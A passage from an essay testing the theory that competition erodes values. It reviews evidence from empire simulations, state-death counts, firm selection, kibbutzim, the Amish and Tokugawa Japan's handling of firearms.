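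According to Assadi, any of three conditions might prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government that could forbid advantageous but unwanted practices. The second is strong coordination among independent groups. His example comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fishers in Alanya, Turkey. In the 1970s they divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They policed the system themselves. Unlike the farmers on Alexander's lake, they knew one another and could see who was cheating.

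The third condition is a strong advantage for defence, which would let a community live as it liked without fear of conquest. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but its nuclear weapons and its artillery within range of Seoul make it far harder to coerce than one would expect from the size of its economy. However, secure borders give choice to a country's rulers, and ordinary North Koreans have very little.

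If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability is at least the probability that all three fail. Assadi does not estimate it, but suppose someone gives a world government a 50 per cent chance. She gives coordination a 40 per cent chance if there is no world government, and defence a 30 per cent chance if there is neither. The chance that all three fail is then

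0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21.

Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs can dismiss the possibility. The confidence required is lower than that suggests, since being about 78 per cent confident of each condition in turn would bring the product down to 1 per cent. But the later estimates assume that the earlier conditions have failed, and a world that had failed to form a government might also be one in which states could not cooperate.

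### The danger of a world authority

Assadi warns that attempts to prevent value erosion may fail or increase other risks. A world government might arise through conquest, and it might not last. If it broke up after a million years, competition could still shape most of life's remaining time on Earth.

Dafoe acknowledges that any political solution to anarchy risks too much centralisation and, at worst, global totalitarianism. He cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued in 2008 that totalitarian states have tended to weaken when new leaders lost faith in the system, partly because they could see that freer countries were doing better. Leaders of a world state would have no freer countries to compare with their own. The Cato Institute makes a similar case for keeping many states, noting that the example of the West helped to end communism in Eastern Europe. On this argument, competition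 between states protects some values even as it erodes others, because people can compare governments and sometimes leave a bad one.

Immanuel Kant faced the same choice in the eighteenth century. According to Democracy Without Borders' review of Mathias Koenig-Archibugi's *The Universal Republic* (2024), Kant thought reason required a world republic but settled for a voluntary association of free states with no power to coerce them. The United Nations resembles that association, and major wars still break out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* says it is uncertain whether a world government would bring peace and freedom or disappoint those who worked for it.

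The speed at which a harm arrives should affect how much power people are willing to concentrate to prevent it. In the worked example, the group that spends on its values still has 91 per cent of its rival's size after 30 years. If values erode at close to that rate, governments have decades to try weaker measures, such as treaties on particular practices, before they consider a world authority that they might never be able to remove. Dafoe similarly notes that people can observe slow harms as they develop, but he adds that nobody may pay enough attention in time. Delay also gives those who profit from competition more power to block new rules. A nuclear war would leave no time to experiment, so the danger of war is a better argument for strong common rules than value erosion is.

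An authority with one narrow task would be less dangerous than a world government. The body that American officials proposed in 1946 would have controlled uranium and atomic plants, but not schools or courts. It would still have needed enough power to stop the United States or the Soviet Union from building bombs, and its members would have had to trust it never to use that power for anything else.

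## Whether competition removes states and firms that hold back

If states and firms that hold back usually came to no harm, there would be little need for an authority to restrain competition. Dafoe's theory depends on strong, lasting competition. Researchers have tried to measure its strength by mapping the growth of empires, counting the states that disappeared and tracking thousands of factories over time. They found that competitive pressure varies greatly between states and companies, and from one century to another.

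### Empires on a grid

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, asked whether warfare could explain where large states arose. Their computer simulation divides Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres across and begins in 1500 BCE with a separate small polity in every farmed square. Polities attack their neighbours. An attacker is more likely to win if it is larger and has more "ultrasocial" traits, which represent institutions that hold large groups together, such as a bureaucracy or a common religion. Mountains help the defender. These institutions take resources to maintain, and polities lose them more easily than they gain them, but a conquered square may adopt those of its conqueror. Large polities sometimes break up, especially if they have few of these traits.

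At the start of the simulation, only the squares bordering the Eurasian steppe, the home of mounted warfare, have advanced military technology, which then spreads from square to square. The more of it an attacker has, the more likely a conquest is to replace the loser's institutions. Large states should therefore appear near the steppe first and elsewhere later. The simulation accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in where and when historical states larger than 100,000 square kilometres existed, up to 1500 CE. Without the spread of military technology, it accounted for only 16 per cent.

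This is good evidence that empires spread from the steppe, but weaker evidence that selection was the reason. The modellers already knew where mounted warfare began, and they wrote rules under which strong institutions give an advantage in war. The simulation shows that such rules could have produced the historical map, though other rules might do so too. Bennett's later model of the same landmass, in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022), matched the historical record only after he added several advances in farming and military efficiency, each in a particular region at a particular time. A theory of competition would not by itself predict where or when those advances came.

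### Iron and cavalry

Nine years after the simulation, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) compared war with other possible causes of social complexity in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*. They used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence, to follow 373 societies in 35 regions from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. They measured each society's scale, the number of levels in its hierarchies and how specialised its government was. They tested 17 possible causes, from irrigation and trade to belief in punishing gods, in more than 100,000 combinations. Each statistical model used conditions in one century to predict complexity in the next, so a cause had to come before its effect.

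Farming and war predicted all three measures. The strongest predictor was the joint spread of iron and cavalry, which the team scored from 0 to 2. In their equation for scale, each point adds 0.16 to the next century's value, so acquiring both adds 0.32. Since one unit of scale stands for a tenfold difference in population and territory, a society that acquired both would be about twice as large (10^0.32 ≈ 2.1) a century later as it would otherwise have been. Growth then slows as the society approaches a new typical size. In the main regions of Eurasia, empires of around three million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did.

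Models based on the services states provide, such as roads and markets, did much worse. The team scored each model on how well it fit the data, with a penalty for each added variable. A model that trails by ten points has almost no support, and these trailed by 23 to 63.

Turchin and colleagues measured weapons and armour, not how often states lost wars or disappeared. They argue that people buy expensive armour when their neighbours threaten them, and they report a correlation above 0.9 between their measure and a separate measure of how intense warfare was. But horses also help states move people and supplies. Turchin and colleagues attribute the small size of the Aztec empire, less than 30,000 square kilometres, mainly to the need to move troops and supplies on foot. Horses could have enlarged states by carrying orders and tax collectors further, even if no ruler ever lost power for lack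 of cavalry.

There are also fewer independent tests than societies, because mounted warfare spread from a single origin. A scoping review, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, found that six of eight quantitative studies of social complexity draw on the Seshat databank, so any error in it would affect most of this research. In 2021 members of the Seshat project retracted a paper in *Nature* on moralising gods after critics objected to its handling of missing data. The 2022 study instead fills gaps repeatedly with plausible values and checks whether the results change.

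In a companion study, *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) found that world population, a society's position on the main routes across Afro-Eurasia, and the spread of iron and horses helped to predict its military technology, while its size and form of government did not. We would expect this if few societies could refuse a useful weapon for long once their neighbours had it, but also if weapons were easy to copy and most rulers wanted them.

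Whatever the cause, large states were slow to form. In a 2022 study of 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BCE, the first large state usually appeared about two thousand years after the adoption of farming, and 23 per cent of the regions still had no large state of their own by 1500 CE.

### When money began to win battles

War does not always favour the state with the better tax system. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, used almost the same formula for victory as the model of early polities in *Why we live in hierarchies*, but included tax revenue as a source of strength. The formula's exponent measures how much money matters in war. By 1780 Poland's revenue was only about 5 per cent of England's. With a gap that large between two otherwise equal states, the richer would win 57 per cent of the wars between them if the exponent were 0.1 and 95 per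 cent if it were 1.

In their model, war hinders state building when the exponent is low. A ruler who raises more tax gains little safety and becomes a more tempting target for poorer neighbours, who have nearly an even chance of beating him. When the exponent is high, rulers of cohesive countries have good reason to build up their revenues. Rulers of divided countries, who would first have to buy off or fight their own nobles, may reasonably stop competing.

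Gennaioli and Voth used 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800 to test whether the richer side was more likely to win. Before 1650 it won less than half the time, and a bigger advantage in revenue did not help. After 1650 it won more often, especially when it was much richer. They attribute the change to cannon, the costly new fortresses that could withstand them, and standing armies. Their main regression is less conclusive. It estimates a larger effect of revenue after 1650, but only 38 of its battles date from before then, so the earlier estimate is too imprecise to show how much the effect changed.

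States diverged as the model predicts. Between 1500 and the 1780s, English taxes per person rose from 1.5 days' urban wages to 15.5, while Ottoman taxes fell from 1.7 to 1.5. After 1650, taxes fell relative to wages in a third of the half-century periods for divided states, compared with an eighth for cohesive ones. Poland, whose assembly of nobles could act only unanimously, had lost all its territory to its neighbours by 1795. But the Ottoman Empire, whose taxes had fallen just as far behind, lasted until 1922.

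These findings qualify Dafoe's theory in two ways. Some governments foresee a competitive threat but do not adapt, because their rulers would lose more by adapting than they expect to gain. And the same amount of fighting can favor strong states in one century but have almost no selective effect in another, depending on what it takes to win battles.

Historians disagree about how unusual early modern Europe was. Gennaioli and Voth count ancient China among the places where frequent war did not produce capable, centralised states. The blog essay *Darwin and War in Ancient China, Sengoku Japan, and Early Modern Europe* disagrees, arguing that long periods of war led to similar institutions in all three places, much as unrelated animals evolve similar bodies. The Chinese state of Qin supports the essay's view. It registered households, taxed and conscripted them directly, and conquered its six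 remaining rivals between 230 and 221 BCE, an unusually decisive outcome for competition between states.

### How often states die

In most periods states have disappeared much more slowly. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, was among the first to count the cases systematically. She considers a state dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Of the roughly 200 states she counted from 1816 onwards, between a quarter and a third died, most of them by force. In her later book, *State Death*, she notes that half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but that such disappearances have been rare since 1945.

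A rough calculation shows how weak this selection is. If half of the countries of 1816 had gone by 1945, a typical country's chance of disappearing was about 0.5 per cent a year. Suppose that this was the risk for states that adopted some useful technology and that states without it faced twice the risk. Suppose also that nobody copied anyone else and that new states resembled the existing ones. The adopters' odds would then grow by 0.5 per cent a year, and they would rise from 1 per cent of all states to half after

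ln(99) / 0.005 ≈ 920 years.

Very few weapons stay useful for that long, so state deaths alone cannot explain why most states had railways, conscription or machine guns within decades.

Not every state that disappeared did so because it was inefficient. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* lists many states that earlier lists omitted, including some in whole regional systems. It counts 134 states in 1816, and the number falls steeply in the mid-nineteenth century and reaches a low point in 1912. Some states were conquered, but others joined larger states by accession or unification, as several German and Italian states did. Fazal argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are in special danger because each rival fears that the other will take them. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, respond with an account based on geography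 and territory. In both accounts, much of the danger comes from a state's location, which new technology would not change.

The strongest evidence against military selection comes from Lemke's *How States Die* (2025). Lemke included "territorial contenders", groups that govern territory without diplomatic recognition, such as the authorities in Somaliland. This gave him many more deaths to study. He found that a state's strength was not related to its death and that winning wars was not associated with longer survival. In a review of the book, the political scientist Gleditsch adds that defeat does raise the risk of death. Both findings can hold if losing a war can destroy a state but winning one leaves it no safer than staying at peace. Gleditsch also notes that Lemke's definition of death is unconventional because it counts some cases in which a contender merely replaces a government.

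A defender of selection could object that states become strong in response to danger, as Prussia did when it built a large army because it had powerful neighbours on several sides. If strong states tend to face greater threats, strength could help them survive and still show no relation to survival across the whole sample. Lemke's result would then be misleading unless he compared states facing similar threats, and threat is harder to measure than military strength.

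States can also lose a lot of territory and still survive. Gennaioli and Voth calculate that 42 European peace settlements between 1500 and 1780 transferred territory equal to 14 per cent of the earth's land surface, much of it in overseas empires. Austria survived after losing Silesia to Prussia in the 1740s, and Prussian officials more than doubled the province's taxes. A more effective administration had replaced a weaker one, but this change would not appear in a count of state deaths.

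Since 1945 even this kind of selection has weakened greatly. Fazal attributes much of the change to new norms about conquest. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States reversed the annexation within months. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has kept its independence. *Sovereignty at the Extremes* (2016), by the political scientist J. C. Sharman, uses very small states to argue that the international system has become permissive enough for weak countries to survive and grow in number. Russia's seizures of Ukrainian land since 2014 show that the norm has limits. But a government that declines a military advantage today is far less likely to lose its country than it would have been in 1800.

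### Learning from other people's wars

Sharman doubts that military selection worked well even before 1945. In *Empires of the Weak* (2020), he disputes the common view that constant war gave Europeans better weapons, tactics and institutions, which let them conquer the rest of the world. He argues that war usually eliminated too few states to weed out bad practices, and that rulers could seldom tell which practices had worked. Wars are infrequent and differ in many ways, so a king who had just won might credit his muskets, his allies or God. He could not test the muskets' effect by repeating the war without them, whereas the Wright brothers could test 200 wings in one autumn.

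Sharman's evidence comes from European expansion overseas. *Myths of military revolution*, an article that makes the same case, observes that the defining features of Europe's military revolution were absent from European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. Sharman attributes European expansion between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries partly to disease in the Americas and deference to strong Asian and African rulers. Asian Review of Books cites his example of Mombasa, where the Portuguese had a European-style fortress but still lost it to the Omanis in 1698.

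This is a strong objection to one account of how Europe rose, but it is less of a problem for the general idea that competition removes weaker states. If European traders deferred to Asian rulers because those rulers were stronger, then strength mattered. In the nineteenth century Europeans conquered most of Africa and much of Asia. Sharman replies that these empires were often prestige projects that brought little military or economic gain, and that they soon fell. That may be true, but even conquests that gained the conquerors little deprived the conquered societies of independence for several generations, and most had European-style armies, borders and ministries when they regained it.

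The main reply to both Fazal and Sharman is that competition can spread military methods through imitation, even if no state is eliminated. After Prussia and its allies defeated France in 1871, France adopted conscription on a wide scale, and armies on several continents began to copy the German one. Chile hired a Prussian captain, Emil Körner, in 1885 to retrain its officers. Chile even copied the spiked helmet, which cadets at its military academy still wear on parade. Sharman could fairly cite the helmet as a sign that governments copy whatever looks successful, whether or not it is useful.

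The order in which countries copied foreign armies helps show whether they acted out of fear or for prestige. In *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), the political scientist João Resende-Santos compared Chile, Argentina and Brazil. Chile had hostile neighbours and began its reforms first. Argentina followed as its border dispute with Chile grew worse, and Brazil, which had less to fear, took longer. If prestige had been the only motive, Brazil would have had no reason to wait. Three countries are a small sample, but the pattern fits Dafoe's idea that people adapt in advance to tests they expect.

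### Markets without maximisers

In the United States, roughly 8 per cent of firms close in a typical year, about fifteen times the rate at which the countries that existed in 1816 disappeared. This makes markets the best place to look for selection, and economists had a theory of it long before Dafoe.

In "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" (1950), Armen Alchian argued that markets can select efficient firms even if no manager knows how to maximise profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. After a while, everyone still driving is on that road. Similarly, firms whose practices happen to be profitable survive, and an economist can predict what the survivors will look like without knowing what they intended. Other firms can copy the survivors without understanding why they succeeded. Alchian also stressed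 that survival requires only a profit, not the largest possible one, so a firm can last as long as its rivals are no better.

Sidney Winter examined the argument in articles of 1964 and 1971 and found that it holds only under several further conditions. Firms must keep doing what made them profitable, or they will grow after dropping the practices that earned the profit. Profitable firms must also expand, since a well-run firm that stays small takes no more customers from its rivals. New firms must not bring back bad practices as fast as old ones fail. Someone must also have tried the best practice, because competition can only spread practices that exist. Even if all this holds, selection tests firms only in conditions that occur, so a bank that would manage a crisis very badly might prosper for thirty years without one.

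Productivity measurements suggest that these conditions often fail. Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found gaps of more than five to one in China and India. Part of each gap is measurement error, since researchers often have figures for sales rather than physical output, which makes a plant that can charge high prices look efficient. But gaps remain even in industries such as concrete, where producers sell very similar goods.

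An experiment in India showed how such gaps persist. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to a random selection of large textile plants near Mumbai. The consultants introduced ordinary routines, such as recording defects and tracking stock, and productivity rose by about 17 per cent in the first year. Many owners had not known of these practices or had not believed they would pay. Better-run firms had not driven out the others because owners trusted only relatives with senior jobs, so the number of men in the family limited a firm's growth. Winter's condition that profitable firms expand therefore did not hold. Tariffs also protected the worse-run firms by keeping out foreign cloth.

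### Where productivity growth comes from

Economists can also measure how much of an industry's improvement comes from selection. An industry's productivity is the average of its plants' productivity, weighted by their market shares. Suppose that plants A and B each have half the market and productivity levels of 100 and 80, so that the average is 90. A then improves to 110 and its share rises to 60 per cent, while B stays at 80. The new average is 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 80 = 98, a gain of 8 that has three parts:

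- 5 from A's improvement at its old share (0.5 × 10)
- 2 from the shift of business to the plant that was already better (0.1 × 10 for A's gain, plus 0.1 × 10 for B's loss)
- 1 from the fact that A grew while it improved (0.1 × 10)

With real data there is a further part for plants that open and close.

Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan applied this method to American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987. Improvement within existing plants accounted for 48 per cent of productivity growth, and the replacement of closing plants by new ones for 26 per cent. Plants that improved while gaining market share contributed another 34 per cent, while a shift in share away from plants that were already more productive subtracted 8 per cent. The same economists later found that replacement mattered much more in American retail. Nearly all the growth in output per worker there in the 1990s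 came from new shops that replaced less productive ones, often as branches of national chains.

Managers may improve their plants because they fear losing business to competitors, so the share due to improvement within plants does not measure how much improvement happened without competition. James Schmitz studied a clear case in the iron ore mines of the United States and Canada. For decades, these mines had faced little competition in the steel towns around the Great Lakes because other producers were far away. In the early 1980s, Brazilian ore began to threaten that market. Output per worker had changed little for years, but it roughly doubled by the end of the decade, mostly because of gains at mines that stayed open. Much of the increase came from relaxing union work rules, such as those that stopped machine operators from doing repairs.

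The miners had valued those rules, which made their work easier and their jobs more secure, but gave them up to keep the mines open. This small-scale value erosion happened within about five years of the threat. But for decades before that, the same workers had kept the rules and the companies had stayed in business.

### Equal pay on the kibbutz

Communities that deliberately live by their own rules offer another kind of evidence. Israel's kibbutzim are collective settlements, the first founded in 1910. For most of the twentieth century, their members owned nearly everything in common and received about the same income whatever work they did. In his history of the kibbutzim, *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018), the economist Ran Abramitzky asked how they could last when an engineer could earn much more by moving to Tel Aviv.

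He found that members with more education and skill were more likely to leave, and that people who expected to earn little outside had the most reason to join. The kibbutzim limited this loss by screening applicants and owning property jointly, so that a member who left gave up a share in the houses, fields and factories. Shared beliefs and life in a small community also kept people there. A wealthy kibbutz could maintain more equality than a poor one because its members had more to lose by leaving.

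In the 1980s that protection weakened. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily while inflation was reducing the real value of their debts. In 1985 the government brought inflation under control, real interest rates rose sharply, and many could not repay their loans. Living standards fell and members left. Kibbutzim began to pay members according to their work in the late 1990s, and roughly three-quarters had done so by the early 2010s. Abramitzky found that richer kibbutzim were more likely to keep equal sharing, as his account predicts.

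Competition for skilled people changed how kibbutz members lived, but very few kibbutzim closed. The change came only after more than seventy years, and it took a financial crisis to bring it about. Counting the surviving settlements would not reveal it.

### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group in North America whose farmers often still use horses, have refused more useful technology than any comparable group in the United States, yet few such groups have grown as fast. Their population rose from about 5,000 in 1900 to more than 400,000 by the mid-2020s. This is growth of about 3.5 per cent a year, which doubles the population every twenty years. Families often have six or more children, and around 85 per cent of those children join the church as adults.

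The Amish judge technologies by their likely effect on the community. Each congregation has its own rules, but most forbid members to use electricity from the public grid or to own cars, which would let families live far apart. They make exceptions when refusing would cost them too much income. In the late 1960s, dairies in Pennsylvania began to require farmers to store milk in refrigerated tanks. The Amish could have lost their milk income, so church leaders in Lancaster County accepted the tanks but had farmers run the coolers from diesel engines. They still refused to let the dairies collect milk on Sundays. Rising land prices have had a larger effect than the dairies' demands, and in the biggest settlements most Amish men now work in carpentry, building or small shops instead of farming.

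The United States shields the Amish from some outside pressures. They refuse military service and rely on the country's army for defense. Congress exempted self-employed members from Social Security in 1965, and in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the Supreme Court let their children leave school after the eighth grade. They also buy steel, medicine and diesel engines from the wider economy, though they limit their own use of its methods. Their example shows that a group can hold back for generations inside a rich and tolerant country, but a whole country that held back would have to find another protector.

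The Amish and the kibbutzim differ partly in whom their rules push away. Equal pay on a kibbutz costs the ablest workers the most, and they can also leave most easily. The Amish help one another in trouble but do not pool incomes, so a good carpenter keeps what he earns. Leaving school at 14 also limits their prospects outside, and using horses and dressing plainly make it hard to belong only partly to the community. These customs may lower an Amish family's income, but they help keep its children Amish, which has mattered more to the group's size over a century.

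Two well-known cases might still mislead, because people write books about unusual communities that last. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) studied 83 communes founded in the United States in the nineteenth century, including many that soon failed. Religious communes that required more sacrifices of their members, such as giving up certain foods or possessions, tended to last longer. Such requirements did not help secular communes last longer. If this holds generally, people can keep up a demanding practice longer when they share a belief that makes the sacrifice worthwhile.

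### Data that could settle it

The dispute over states has lasted partly because historians know when many states adopted firearms, railways or conscription, but seldom know which governments considered and rejected them. A useful dataset would take every state and contender on the newer lists, date its decision on each of several military technologies, and measure the threats it faced beforehand. It would then record separately whether a state that declined was conquered, lost territory, later adopted the technology or carried on unharmed. If selection is strong, exposed states that declined should lose territory or reverse their decision much sooner than sheltered ones. If Sharman is right, even exposed states that declined should fare about as well as neighbours that adopted the technology.

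Economists are closer to having the data they need, because national statistical offices already follow individual firms and some now ask which technologies they use. Linking those answers to later sales and closures would show how quickly firms lose ground after declining a technology, and whether a tariff or a distant market slows the loss. The surveys would also have to record why each firm declined. A baker who turns down a machine because it would not be profitable is not holding back, and counting her with bakers who gave up profit to keep working by hand would make holding back look safer than it is.

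## How long a society can hold back: Japan from 1543 to 1868

Dafoe's test case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers from 1603 to 1868. In his account, Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and the new weapons helped to unify the country after about a century of civil war. The Tokugawa then gathered the gunsmiths in one place and largely eliminated firearms, which protected a social order headed by the samurai, the hereditary warriors. That order fell after four American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the shogunate paid gunsmiths not to make guns until people forgot the technology. He called Japan's choice "time limited" because it lasted only until Western powers decided to force a different one.

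The part of this account about guns rests on *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, and Japanese historians reject the book's main claim. If the account were right, the case would be close to an ideal test, because Japan would have given up a military advantage, kept its independence for two centuries and changed course only when stronger outsiders forced it to.

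### The spread of the matchlock

According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's ministry of transport and tourism, the lord of the southern island of Tanegashima bought two matchlock muskets from the Portuguese and had a swordsmith copy them. A matchlock fires when the trigger lowers a burning cord into the powder. Japanese smiths were soon making thousands of matchlocks. In the campaign of 1600 that brought the Tokugawa to power, the Date family of northern Japan fielded 1,200 gunners in a force of about 2,700.

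It is less clear that guns unified the country. Every major warlord had them, so guns alone cannot explain why one side won. Morillo argues in *Guns and Government in Europe and Japan* that stronger government drove the change in Japanese warfare. On this view, a lord could make much use of muskets only once he was able to tax his land and to feed and drill large bodies of foot soldiers.

### Guns in the villages

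Perrin argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, counters with evidence that Japanese historians found in the records of the domains, the territories that lords governed under the shogun. In parts of the Kumamoto domain, the number of firearms held by villagers rose by a third, from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641. In Matsumoto in 1687, villagers held more than 1,000 firearms and the domain's warriors only about 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836.

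Perrin's mistake is understandable, because a famous decree of 1588 ordered villagers to hand over swords, bows, spears and firearms. Enomoto points out that its second article mentions only swords, and that officials mainly wanted to stop villagers from carrying swords so that anyone could tell a warrior from a farmer. After a large revolt in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels in his territory, but his successor returned them in 1639.

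Enomoto also cites the American historian David Howell, who rejected Perrin's account in a 2009 article on villages near Edo (now Tokyo). Howell found that for much of the period people thought of guns as farm tools for killing boar and deer or scaring them off the crops. In 1839 the people of one village, Sanbagawa, counted 94 guns before an official inspection and then found six more. From the 1840s, as armed gangs and masterless samurai became more of a threat, villagers began to treat the same guns as weapons, which they could hardly have done if the country had forgotten how to use them.

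Some evidence supports Perrin. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, an essay that retells his argument, quotes a US Navy officer who visited Tanegashima in 1855 and thought the islanders scarcely knew how to use firearms. But the officer was a foreigner on a short visit, and villagers had good reason not to show him their guns. The domain registers are better evidence, and they probably undercount guns, since people also hid them from the inspectors.

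People did hold back from using guns on one another. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to destroy any village whose people took up bows, spears or firearms in a quarrel over land or water. Historians also describe an informal understanding between lords and villagers. Protesters who brought guns fired them only as signals, and lords did not shoot at protesters, partly because a lord who did would lose standing with the people he governed.

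### What the shogunate did stop

Even if the Japanese kept their guns, they may have stopped improving them. Most historians attribute the stagnation to peace. Peter Lorge, quoted in *Putting the genie back in the barrel*, wrote that peace made Japan's gunpowder revolution irrelevant, and Conrad Totman wrote that "guns went out of style because war ended". In a 2013 article partly defending Perrin, Alexander Astroth argued that the shogunate deliberately ended gun manufacturing and innovation. From 1607 it required gunsmiths to work in one town, Nagahama, and to clear every order with the government. It then approved almost no orders but its own, and paid the smiths a salary whether or not they made anything.

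Production figures support Astroth up to a point. Gunsmiths in the port of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653, decades after the last great siege of the civil wars ended in 1615, which suggests that peace alone had not destroyed the demand for guns. By about 1700 they were making no more than 500 a year, and the steepest falls followed new licensing rules, which the shogunate imposed around Edo in 1657 and across the country in the 1680s. In Matsumoto, inspectors confiscated about 500 of the 1,040 guns they counted. The shogunate therefore reduced the number of guns people made and owned, though it never came close to eliminating them.

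The figures are weaker evidence about innovation, since a country can make many guns without improving them. European gunsmiths moved on to the flintlock, which needs no burning cord, and later to percussion caps and cartridges loaded at the breech. Apart from a few imports, the Japanese used only matchlocks until 1854. They knew of flintlocks from 1643, but a shogun who received one from a Dutch captain in 1721 treated it as a curiosity. MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan* describes how smiths in Kunitomo, part of the Nagahama district, kept making barrels lighter and improving the locks. Farmers did not need better guns to scare boar, and no army was placing orders. The rules and the peace both discouraged invention, and since the rules also helped to keep the peace, the Japanese record alone is not enough to separate their effects.

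### Competition under one ruler

These corrections don't refute Dafoe's theory, but they weaken his example. The theory's first condition is strong and lasting competition, which Japan lacked from the 1630s until the nineteenth century. If rivalry makes weapons improve, they should stagnate without it, and Japan's did. But a country that stops improving its muskets because it has no wars to fight has given up very little. If Japan had renounced a weapon that still gave an advantage, as Perrin claimed, that would have been a much harder test of whether a society can hold back.

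The shogunate also stopped an arms race among some 260 lords who had recently been at war. Each lord had to spend alternate years in Edo and leave his wife and heir there permanently, in effect as hostages. The journeys and the second household used up money that might have paid for an army. From 1615 most lords could keep only one castle, and they needed permission to repair it. A lord who armed less than he could afford to was in little danger, because the shogunate was limiting his neighbours too.

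Some lords did not trust this arrangement. MLIT records that the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn gun making, then set up a hidden gun works in his own territory that operated until the nineteenth century. Such cheating did not break the peace, perhaps because no single domain could hope to defeat the shogun and his allies. Within Japan, the shogunate resembled the authority Bostrom thought necessary to control competition, and it lasted two and a half centuries. It also kept peasants under hereditary warriors and punished whole villages for fighting. It had no power over foreigners with better ships.

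### What bought the time

Rob Wiblin suggested to Dafoe that Japan could fall behind because the sea protected it, and that it would have had far less freedom to do so on the steppes of Asia. The sea cannot be the whole explanation, because Europeans conquered Java, Sri Lanka and much of the Philippines, which are also islands. Japan was much harder to attack. It sent more than 150,000 soldiers to invade Korea in 1592, and in 1582 a senior Jesuit, Alessandro Valignano, had advised the governor of the Philippines that a people so brave and so used to arms could not be conquered. The guns and armies Japan built up during its civil wars thus helped to protect it in the peaceful period that followed.

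Japan's potential enemies were also far away or had little reason to attack. The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644, never tried to invade. The Dutch accepted confinement to Dejima, a tiny artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, because the trade was profitable. Until about 1800 no European state could have brought a large army to Japan and supplied it there.

Keeping most foreigners out is a better example of holding back than the guns are, because the shogunate gave up trade and knowledge it could have had. But for most of the period the loss was small. In 1700 there were no steamships or factory-made rifles to buy. The military gap became dangerous only in the first half of the nineteenth century, so holding back put Japan at a serious disadvantage for perhaps fifty of the two hundred years.

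Japan had warnings during those fifty years. In 1808 a British frigate, HMS *Phaeton*, entered Nagasaki under a Dutch flag and threatened to burn the ships in the harbour unless it received supplies. The garrison had only a small fraction of its required men, and the magistrate gave in and then killed himself. In 1825 the shogunate ordered coastal lords to fire on foreign ships. It withdrew the order in 1842, after learning that Britain had defeated China in the First Opium War. Takashima Shūhan, a Nagasaki official, drilled troops with Dutch muskets and cannon near Edo in 1841, but his opponents had him arrested the following year.

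Some Japanese officials had thus begun to adapt to the foreign threat before Perry came, as vicarious selection predicts, so the case is less clear-cut than Dafoe thought. Takashima's arrest shows why seeing a danger may not be enough to make a society adapt to it.

### Perry and the fall of the shogunate

The United States had gained California in 1848 and wanted harbours and coal for ships crossing to China. Commodore James Biddle had asked for trade in 1846 and left when the shogunate refused, but Perry would not leave until officials accepted a letter from the president. Two of his four ships were steamers, which could move against the wind. Their hulls were wooden, although Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the ships were made of metal. Perry told the Japanese that he would come back with more ships, and in 1854 he did. He obtained a treaty that opened two ports to American ships. In 1858,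 treaties with five powers allowed general trade, fixed tariffs at low rates and gave foreigners the right to be tried only in their own consuls' courts.

The shogunate reversed its policy on weapons within two years. It lifted its ban on large ships in 1853, and in 1855 it planned to make 10,000 guns at an armoury in Edo. But it could not afford to rearm the country alone, so it had to let the lords rearm too, which removed the restraint that had kept them weak. In 1865 the domain of Chōshū bought about 7,000 rifles through foreign merchants in Nagasaki. It defeated the shogun's forces the next year, and in 1868 Chōshū and its ally Satsuma overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name.

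These two domains are better evidence for Dafoe's theory than the story of the guns. Many of their samurai had wanted to drive the foreigners out by force. Chōshū fired on Western ships in 1863, and a joint fleet destroyed its coastal guns in 1864. British ships bombarded Satsuma's capital, Kagoshima, in 1863. Leaders in both domains concluded that they could not expel the foreigners with the weapons they had. Within a few years of these defeats, they gave up their strongly preferred policy of keeping the West out and turned to Western merchants for arms and ships.

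The new Meiji government then dismantled the order that the Tokugawa had protected. It abolished the domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873, which ended the samurai's claim to be the country's soldiers. In 1876 it stopped their stipends and banned everyone except soldiers, police and other officials from carrying swords. Enomoto notes that civilians could still own them.

### Japan, China and Siam

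Comparing Japan with China and Siam (now Thailand) helps show how much choice remained once the Western powers arrived. Between 1842 and 1858, all three signed similar treaties under threat, giving up control of their tariffs and letting foreigners answer to their own countries' courts. None managed to stay closed, so they had almost no choice about whether to open.

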